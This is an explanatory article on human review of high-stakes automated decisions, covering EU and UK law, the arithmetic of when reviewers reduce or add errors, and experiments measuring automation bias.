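# Human review of high-stakes automated decisions before they take effect: how well it works

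## What is human review before a decision takes effect?

Public authorities, banks, insurers and armed forces use computer systems to work out decisions about people, and in many cases a person must approve the result before it takes effect. For example, a woman loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit. A system at the benefits office works out whether she qualifies, for how long and for how much, and recommends a refusal. A case handler then reviews the recommendation. If he approves it, the office refuses her claim. If he notices that the system has misread her employment record, he changes the result, and she probably never learns of the correction. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists a nearly identical system among its examples of high-risk uses under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

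The case handler is carrying out prior review, which means he checks an automated decision before it takes effect and has the power to change or stop it. An automated decision here is one that a computer system produces, or a recommendation that will become a decision unless a person intervenes. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that use AI, and the difference matters little to a claimant who loses her benefit. The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, calls the time before an output takes effect the "critical window" because a person can still prevent the harm.

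Prior review happens before a decision takes effect, unlike monitoring and appeals. A driver who watches a semi-autonomous car steer itself is monitoring it, because the car acts first and the driver steps in if something looks wrong. An appeal comes later still, and the person who lost has to start it. The unemployed woman would have to receive the refusal, understand it, suspect a mistake and write in, all while going without the money. *Recital 58* of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes claimants as dependent on their benefits and vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

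The reviewer also needs power over the result. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group whose members could comment on the system, but according to the EDPS, they could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The group therefore could not review decisions in the sense meant here.

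Advice that a person may ignore is harder to distinguish from an automated decision. In principle, advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an automated decision takes effect unless somebody objects. In practice, officials can start treating advice as a decision without any change in the rules. From 2017, the police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements and recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default wherever staff rely heavily on it.

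The Commission draws a similar line, based mainly on how much a system's output influences the decision rather than on who signs it. A program that summarises medical reports for a case handler is exempt from the high-risk duties, so long as the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about a particular claimant is subject to those duties, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision, because its answers materially influence that decision.

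### The four results of a review

An automated decision is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either overrides it (changes or rejects it) or lets it stand, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated decision is wrong** | Error caught | Error missed |
| **Automated decision is right** | Right decision overturned | Right decision confirmed |

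Three rates follow from the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides. The wrong-override rate is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overrides. The override rate is the share of all decisions that the reviewer overrides, for good reasons or bad. If *e* stands for the share of automated decisions that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate and *w* for the wrong-override rate, then:

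override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

The override rate is easy to get from an organisation's records, but it is a poor measure of how well review works because it counts correct and mistaken overrides alike. Suppose a system produces 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each go through all of them and override 100, a rate of 10%. The first reviewer corrects 90 errors and overturns 10 correct refusals. This leaves 20 wrong decisions, made up of the 10 errors she missed and the 10 she introduced. The second reviewer chooses which 100 refusals to override at random. On average, he corrects 10 errors and overturns 90 correct refusals, which leaves 180 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed the refusals.

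Very low and very high override rates are both ambiguous. The law firm DLA Piper says in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that a process with almost no overrides may have an excellent system or staff who rely on it too much. Many overrides may mean a badly calibrated system, an unsuitable task, poor training or a confusing screen. The override rate is informative only when someone knows from another source how often the system errs. If 10% of refusals are wrong and reviewers override 0.5% of refusals, they catch at most 5% of the errors.

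A reviewer of fixed skill becomes less useful, and eventually harmful, as the automated system improves. Review lowers the number of wrong decisions only when the reviewer catches more errors than he adds, that is, when *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *w*. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions. If the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, he catches 60 and adds 45, so the total falls from 100 to 85. If the system makes only 10 errors in 1,000, he catches 6 and adds about 50, so the total rises from 10 to about 54.

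This calculation weights all mistakes equally. An authority may reasonably consider it worse to refuse rent money to someone entitled to it than to pay someone who is not. If so, it should accept many wrong overrides to avoid one missed error. The calculation also assumes a yes-or-no decision. When the system sets an amount, a reviewer can spot a wrong figure and replace it with another wrong one.

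Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Its effects are counted in the "error missed" cell of the table. According to the EDPS, it can arise because the output frames the choice before the reviewer has thought about it, because the reviewer trusts the system's apparent expertise in specialised matters, or because he may feel unqualified to disagree. Fear of the consequences has a similar effect, since a reviewer who overrides the system may have to answer for it if the system was right. A low catch rate does not prove automation bias, though, because a reviewer who never sees the claimant's payslips will also miss errors in her income, however sceptical he is of computers.

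### Reasons for requiring a person

Officials and companies most readily justify human review by saying that people correct mistakes. *Better together?*, a study of human oversight and fairness in EU law by Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), gives the example of airline passenger data. Software flags passengers who might be criminals, and police officers review the results before deciding whether to investigate anyone further, partly because the officers are supposed to offset the software's bias. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge the standard objections that overseers may rely on the system too much, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. They still judge that the extra safeguard seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. Whether it is preferable depends on two things researchers can measure: how often reviewers catch the system's errors (the catch rate)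 and how often they override correct decisions (the wrong-override rate).

People also value moral judgement as distinct from accuracy, since a system can apply a rule correctly and still treat someone badly. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher who sees a student fail exam after exam, talks to him, and learns that he has an undiagnosed disability or has to care for siblings at home. She can then extend a deadline or set another form of assessment, where a rigid standard would have penalised him for his circumstances. On this view, the reviewer's job is to notice what the people who wrote the rule did not foresee, and to respond to it as one person to another.

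A third reason for human review is accountability. The law does not treat software as a person, so nobody can sue it for compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit does not make it more careful. If a named official approves each refusal, that official can answer for it. This argument has a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons, and Corrêa and colleagues cite a 2021 report in which the European Parliament stressed that humans must always keep meaningful control of AI-enabled weapons. But the EDPS warns organisations not to add a person to deflect accountability for what the system does, and an official who signs hundreds of refusals that he had no means of checking would serve that purpose.

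The last reason is dignity. The lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary on EU privacy law, that the law protects people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. On this view, a human should consider the unemployed woman's case even if the system never made a mistake.

Counting errors can test only how well review corrects them. A study that finds a catch rate of 20% weakens the case for review as a filter for mistakes, but no catch rate, even a perfect one, shows whether review respects the claimant's dignity. That depends on whether the official actually considered the claimant, so a hurried signature would not be enough. Accountability depends on who signed, with what authority, and whether a court or a superior can hold that person to account.

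Moral judgement also affects how errors are counted, because any catch rate depends on what "right" is taken to mean. Suppose an automated system refuses a claim because the claimant missed a deadline while she was in hospital. The rules require the refusal, but the reviewer pays her anyway. The reviewer has overturned a right decision if "right" means what the rules require, but has caught an error if it means what a fair official would do.

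### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, deals with prior human review only indirectly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights look more like an appeal than prior review. But because the prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it does not apply if a human genuinely makes the decision before it takes effect, and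 disputes are then about what counts as genuine.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The ruling, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), is usually called *SCHUFA*, after a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It maintained that its clients made the actual decisions.

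The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a risk that companies could circumvent the rule when one calculates the score and another signs off on the decision. The applicant would also struggle to get an explanation, since the scoring company would not owe her one and the bank generally would not have one to give. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the individual invokes it.

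The ruling makes it risky to rely on a human signature at the end of an automated process, but its reach is limited. The CJEU did not examine how carefully bank staff had looked at applications or set a percentage at which a score becomes decisive. It used the pattern of refusals to establish that the score significantly affected applicants, and did not need to ask whether the refusals were correct.

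Under *Article 14* of the AI Act (European Commission text, as consolidated in July 2026), companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26, as DLA Piper summarises it, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

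The oversight measures in Article 14 of the EU AI Act let people intervene, but they generally don't require anyone to approve each decision in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, where software recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. In a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators justified the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match and allowed the person operating the system to be one of the two. EU or national legislators can waive the requirement if they consider two checks disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

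The Act also covers less than people often assume. Its high-risk list includes systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits, but the list's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing, and the Commission's examples place the handling of health insurance claims outside it. Article 14 may therefore not apply at all to an insurer's system for denying claims.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits and biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service before those dates come under the duties only if their designs change significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which providers and public authorities must bring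 into line by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs its software in 2026 could therefore have almost four years before it has to comply with Article 14.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the amended UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers may specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

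The consequences of failing the test are milder in Britain than in the EU. Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime with safeguards. Tight restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Otherwise, a British organisation may generally let a system decide alone if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Many claimants therefore have a right to human intervention only after they have been refused.

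None of these provisions sets a minimum catch rate. The EDPS comes closest to a test of results by defining meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the decisions, but it says it is not offering a legal interpretation. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still difficult to define when oversight under the AI Act is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias, and testing compliance will be complex. The British privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports in its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that it has found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

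## How does a reviewer check a decision, and when does checking help?

The legal rules don't specify what the case handler should do between opening the claimant's file and signing the refusal. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene and then intervenes. They tried this framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In a benefits office, the loop divides into smaller steps, and a review can fail at any of them.

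### The steps of a review

The handler starts with a screen that shows a recommendation to refuse, probably with a short reason and a summary of the claimant's work history, and perhaps a figure for the system's confidence. The fact he needs may be missing, late or scattered over several systems. He may overlook it if, say, it is one wrong date in a table of forty rows. Or he may notice it and misinterpret it. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate failures because they need separate remedies. A clearer layout, for example, doesn't help a handler whose screen lacks the date.

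An office may also use software to choose which cases reach a reviewer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider this helpful because a reviewer can understand a few cases better than many. However, the reviewer never sees errors in cases the software doesn't select.

A handler cannot find some mistakes by checking the machine's file, because the file itself is wrong. If an employer reported the wrong leaving date, a handler who only repeats the calculation will reach the same mistaken refusal. To catch the error, he needs information the system did not use, such as the dismissal letter or a phone call to the claimant. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare call workers whose screens sometimes showed miscalculated risk scores. The workers' decisions tracked the correct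 score, which they could not see, more closely than the displayed score, so they were evidently using other information.

The handler then forms a view of the claim, which the recommendation can influence if he has already seen it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The score acts as an anchor, and the judge becomes more alert to facts that fit it. One remedy is independent-first review, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's. However, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which this kind of procedure did not make physicians better overseers.

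If a reviewer's own view matches the system's recommendation, he approves it, but the match is weak evidence if both relied on the same error, such as a wrong date. If they differ, he has to judge which is more likely to be wrong, and people often do this badly. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches correct at three times the actual rate.

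Some deference to the system is reasonable, though. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who classifies things with a system's help. In the model, the person does best by using two standards of evidence, depending on the system's answer. The handler would therefore need less evidence to confirm a recommended refusal than to reverse it. How much less depends on how often the system is right about similar claims.

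Next he must decide how much doubt justifies an override. If wrongly refusing and wrongly paying are equally bad, he should override when the refusal is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad, a 20% chance of error is enough, because overriding five such refusals would, on average, correct one and cause four wrong payments. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear guidelines on when to intervene. Without them, two equally capable handlers can agree that a refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, and one will override it while the other lets it stand.

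Finally, the reviewer records what he did and why. This requirement can change the decision. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining the override. An office that requires reasons only for overrides makes approval the easier choice. The record also matters if someone later challenges the refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that experts could examine the time stamps of past decisions for signs of inattention, since a single decision will rarely prove automation bias.

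### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argue that a person needs four things to achieve this: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change the result. A reviewer clearly lacks it if the stop button isn't connected to anything. Less obviously, a reviewer lacks it if the form allows corrections only for certain listed mistakes and the actual mistake, such as a misread date, isn't on the list. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for checking compliance with Article 14, including whether overseers can correct outputs beyond predefined exceptions.

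Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which actions are available and what effects they would have. A reviewer can know enough while still being unsure about a lot. A handler who sees the refusal but not the employment record doesn't know enough, and neither does one who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning.

A person has self-control if they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep or a badly designed job can remove it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Telling that person to concentrate is unlikely to help much.

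Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four to check from outside. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His power, knowledge and self-control make him more dangerous. A decent person with conflicting duties can also lack fitting intentions. A hiring manager who is supposed to correct unfairness, but also to invite only the strongest candidates, may neglect fairness if it requires inviting people who look weaker on paper.

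On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An official who signed the refusal but could not see the file or change the result was therefore not morally responsible for it.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee that review reduces errors, because an alert, well-informed and well-meaning handler can still overturn more right decisions than wrong ones.

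### Skill and threshold

Signal detection theory, a model of how people pick out a signal from background noise, helps explain how this happens. Suppose each refusal raises some doubt in the handler's mind. Wrong refusals raise more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap because some correct refusals look odd and some wrong ones look ordinary.

His *sensitivity* is his ability to tell the two groups apart. Researchers write it as d′ ("d prime"), which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines as the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, he does no better than chance. His *threshold* is the amount of doubt at which he acts. Lowering it means he catches more errors but also overturns more correct refusals, and raising it reduces both. Only greater sensitivity lets him catch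 more errors without overturning more correct refusals.

A manager who tells staff to "be more critical" may therefore change how much evidence they require without improving their skill. The design of the screen can do the same. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), measures of accuracy and of agreement with the AI do not show whether a design has changed this threshold. An office could easily mistake a change in its reviewers' caution for a change in their skill.

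Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Inaccuracy is simpler to detect because the reviewer can check a fact, such as whether the claimant worked the required number of weeks. To detect unfairness, the reviewer also needs a standard of fairness, which someone has to choose.

Laux and Ruschemeier reuse an example of their own in which software selects candidates for job interviews. Under the provider's standard, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate of 0.30 is 75% of the men's 0.40, so the selection doesn't meet the standard. The overseer may do this calculation correctly and still judge the process fair.

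Her decision has two possible explanations. She may accept the 80% standard but have a high threshold of evidence for acting on it, which is understandable when one more invitation would have closed the gap. Or she may reject the standard, in which case she and the provider disagree about what an error is, and nobody can calculate her catch rate until they settle it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's statistic does not bind her, because she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on numerical tests.

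### When review lowers the number of errors

Once there is an agreed standard, we can calculate whether review helps. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 5%, or 500, are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a wrong-override rate of 4% checks them all. He corrects 300 errors and misses 200, but he also overturns 380 of the 9,500 right decisions. That leaves 580 errors, 80 more than without review.

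The reviewer wrongly overrides 4% of the correct decisions. Because correct decisions outnumber incorrect ones 19 to 1, 380 of his 680 overrides are mistakes.

The general condition follows from comparing the share of wrong decisions before and after review. As before, *e* is the share of automated decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong-override rate. After review, the wrong decisions consist of the missed errors, *e* × (1 − *c*), and the introduced ones, (1 − *e*) × *w*. Review helps if

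*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w* < *e*

Subtracting *e* × (1 − *c*) from both sides gives the break-even condition:

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Review reduces errors only when the catch rate times the share of wrong decisions exceeds the wrong-override rate times the share of right decisions. Here the reviewer corrects 0.60 × 0.05 = 3.0% of all decisions but wrongly overrides 0.04 × 0.95 = 3.8%. To break even, he would need to raise his catch rate to 76% or cut his wrong-override rate to about 3.2%.

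He may be able to do better than that without becoming more skilled. Signal detection theory usually assumes that doubt follows two bell curves of equal width, here one for correct decisions and one for wrong ones. Under that assumption, his two rates correspond to a d′, the measure of his skill at telling them apart, of about 2. The table keeps d′ fixed and changes only how much doubt he requires before he overrides a decision.

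| Doubt required | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Missed | Introduced | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 0% | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Strong | 32% | 0.67% | 340 | 64 | 404 |
| Moderate | 60% | 4% | 200 | 380 | 580 |
| Slight | 84% | 16% | 80 | 1,520 | 1,600 |

When the same reviewer, with the same evidence, overrides a decision only if he strongly doubts it, his review changes from harmful to useful, even though his catch rate falls by almost half. A high catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a review is good. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take advice from AI and similarly finds that leaning towards accepting the advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt it when the person is more accurate.

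### Weighting the errors

These totals give every mistake equal weight. In the original example, the reviewer prevents 300 wrong decisions but wrongly overrides 380 correct ones. Review therefore reduces total harm only if a missed error does more than 380 ÷ 300, or about 1.27, times as much harm as a wrong override. That threshold is easy to meet when the missed error is a refusal that leaves an entitled person without rent money. With a loan application, the bank loses a little profit on a wrong refusal and the whole loan on a wrong approval, so whether review helps depends on which of these errors the machine tends to make.

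The weights also affect which threshold is best. If a missed error counts twice as much as a wrong override, the moderate threshold is better than no review, but the strong threshold is better still. If a missed error counts five times as much, the moderate threshold is the best of the four.

The choice of these weights is partly political. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias is the only bias Article 14 of the AI Act mentions. They suggest reading this as a decision to tolerate human error as long as power does not shift to the machine. Providers would then have an incentive to design systems that encourage too many overrides. But mistaken overrides harm the organisation using the system and the people whose correct decisions a reviewer overturns.

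Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes this in a rule for software that reads data fields from documents. A person should check a field only if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*

where *q* is the probability that the software has read the field correctly, *r* the probability that it is still wrong after review, *k* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. Suppose 1% of fields are wrong after review, a check costs €2 and an error costs €100. The right side is then 0.97, so it makes sense to check a field whose reading is 95% likely to be correct, and to accept one at 98%. If the reviewer is poor enough, or checks are expensive enough relative to errors, the right side drops to zero or below and no field is worth checking.

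The reviewer of the 10,000 decisions fails this test even if he works for free, because 5.8% of decisions are wrong after his review, compared with 5% for the machine alone.

### Why a more accurate machine is harder to improve on

*Human oversight of AI*, a popular article in In-Mind, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones. To illustrate, suppose the diagnosis is a simple yes or no, the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, and her diagnosis always replaces DocBot's when they disagree. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 80 of DocBot's 100 errors but also overturns 180 of its 900 correct diagnoses, so her review increases the number of wrong diagnoses from 100 to 200.

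She would do better to overrule DocBot only when she has strong evidence, and the more accurate the machine is, the stronger that evidence must be. In the benefits office, a certain gap in the employment record might be ten times as common among wrong refusals as among right ones. If the system errs in 20% of refusals, a refusal with such a gap has a 71% chance of being wrong, and the handler should override it if he cares only about the number of errors. If the system errs in 5% of refusals, the chance is 34%, and at 1% it is only 9%. The gap is equally informative in all three cases, but the chance falls because wrong refusals are rarer.

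A more accurate machine also leaves less room for wrong overrides. If the machine errs in 20% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors can overturn up to 15% of its correct decisions before introducing more errors than they fix. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, the limit is only 0.6%.

Reviewers probably become less able to catch errors as AI systems improve, although the discussion so far has assumed that their skill stays the same. In-Mind cites research suggesting that people find it harder to distinguish accurate from inaccurate outputs when systems are more advanced. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is also especially likely with a reliable system, because it is rational for reviewers to focus elsewhere when checking almost never finds an error. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can develop into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

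Review can still help when a machine is accurate overall, because its errors may be concentrated in certain kinds of cases. The machine's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the cases the reviewer sees. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that handing a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on that group. In its environmental case study, the formula gave a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, and the measured value was between 90% and 95%.

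The reviewer with the 60% catch rate and 4% wrong-override rate corrects as many errors as he introduces when 6.25% of decisions are wrong. If the office can pick out 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, 15% of which are wrong, and he reviews only those, he corrects 180 errors and introduces 68. The total number of errors across all 10,000 cases falls from 500 to 388. This assumes that his rates hold on those 2,000 cases, but he may well have trouble with the same claims that the software gets wrong.

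## How many wrong decisions do reviewers catch in experiments?

The 60% catch rate in the last example is only an illustration. Measuring a real catch rate requires knowing which automated decisions are wrong, and in a working benefits office usually nobody knows. In experiments, researchers write the machine's recommendations themselves, make some of them wrong, and count how often people accept the wrong ones.

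### Heart sounds and a failing machine

The heart-sound experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), tests how well reviewers catch errors when an automated system malfunctions. Forty-eight people listened to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from what the researchers presented as an AI system. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. The researchers told all of them that the system had reached 96% accuracy in earlier tests.

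The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI's recommendations were right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half used independent-first review, rated their confidence in their first answer, and could change that answer after seeing the recommendation. Their first answers show how well people did without AI.

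Accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Accuracy on the unaided first answers did not decline significantly, so the advice probably caused the drop, rather than harder recordings or tiredness.

The last block is the easiest to interpret because every recommendation in it was wrong and there were only two possible answers. Every correct answer was therefore an override, and the 58% is a catch rate. Random guessing would have caught 50%. The independent-first group caught 52% and the other group 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One block with 24 people in each group is weak evidence that independent-first review does harm, but nothing in this experiment suggests that it helps.

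In the first block, participants instead lost accuracy by overturning correct recommendations. The machine was right nine times out of ten, so accepting every recommendation would have beaten the participants, who averaged only about eight right. They must have overturned about 9.5% of the correct recommendations if they all missed the single planted error, and about 21% if they all caught it.

Participants overrode individual recommendations, but few realised that the system was failing. Six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned its declining reliability when the researchers asked open questions afterwards, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes. A hospital needs somebody to notice such a failure, because a physician who only corrects her own patient's result leaves the faulty system running for other patients.

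Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The person and the machine together must do better than the machine alone and no worse than the person alone. Participants failed at least one of these standards in every block. In the first block, they did worse than the machine. In the other three, they did better than the machine but worse than people working without it.

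An office that already runs the software and is deciding whether to pay for reviewers should use the first standard. An office that still decides claims by hand and is deciding whether to buy the software should use the second. The first standard is very easy to meet when the software is bad. For example, if the software is always wrong, a reviewer improves on it by overriding a single decision.

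The experiment has important limits. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last one, so it is unclear how much of the final result those pictures caused. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a drop from 90% to 0% in 40 cases.

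### Diagnoses, verdicts and emissions tables

Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't reliably protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

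The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Their leading diagnoses were 90.5% and 76.1% accurate, respectively. These averages include the three unaltered cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's accuracy on the altered cases was about 62%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the physicians who read the bad advice may have done even worse.

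The trial has no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians did worse than they would have unaided. It also has no untrained group. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, that the trial therefore shows only that training didn't prevent the harm in these 44 people, not that training is useless.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to that of an official who approves a recommendation. Their screen showed an AI assessment and two buttons, to confirm or modify it. They modelled the screen on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. In the first experiment, 150 laypeople in Spain read three criminal cases with witness testimony, and the AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as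 high or low. The AI's rating contradicted the testimony in the third case.

Only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7%) accepted the wrong rating. If rejecting it counts as catching the error, 83% caught it. But participants who rejected the rating had to choose a replacement from high, medium and low, and only 58 of the 150 (39%) chose the one the testimony supported. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option, which is halfway between the automated rating and the one the testimony supported.

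About half of the participants gave their own verdict before they saw the AI's, and 66% of these first verdicts were right. After they saw the wrong rating, only 43% were right, not significantly better than the 34% in the group that saw the rating first. Agudo and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings. They removed the ambiguous testimony so that the right verdict would be obvious. Fewer than a quarter of participants accepted any of the wrong ratings, but only about 30% gave the right verdict in all three of those cases.

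The largest of these experiments used a more clerical task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table, they gave a figure that they said came from an AI and asked whether it was correct. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

Workers' success at catching errors depended mostly on the type of error. They caught 82% of typos in the AI's figures, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong row or column of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One figure looked wrong but was technically right, and 79% of workers wrongly overrode it. In a benefits office, a handler will probably spot a garbled date much more often than a misapplied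 exception to the residence rules.

By contrast, the factors Beck and colleagues deliberately varied had small effects. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong. Workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, when they had to type in the correct value after each rejection.

### When the reviewer makes the machine worse

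*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested how people respond to mistakes a statistical model makes by itself, rather than errors planted by researchers. The study asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American high school students' scores on a maths test from a short profile of each student. Participants chose whether to receive an estimate from the model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

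People who could adjust the estimates changed 63% of them, and the average change across all estimates was 6.9 points. Their final predictions missed by 18.0 points on average, slightly more than the 17.4 for the group that had no choice, although review is supposed to reduce errors. Those who could adjust were also more confident in their predictions.

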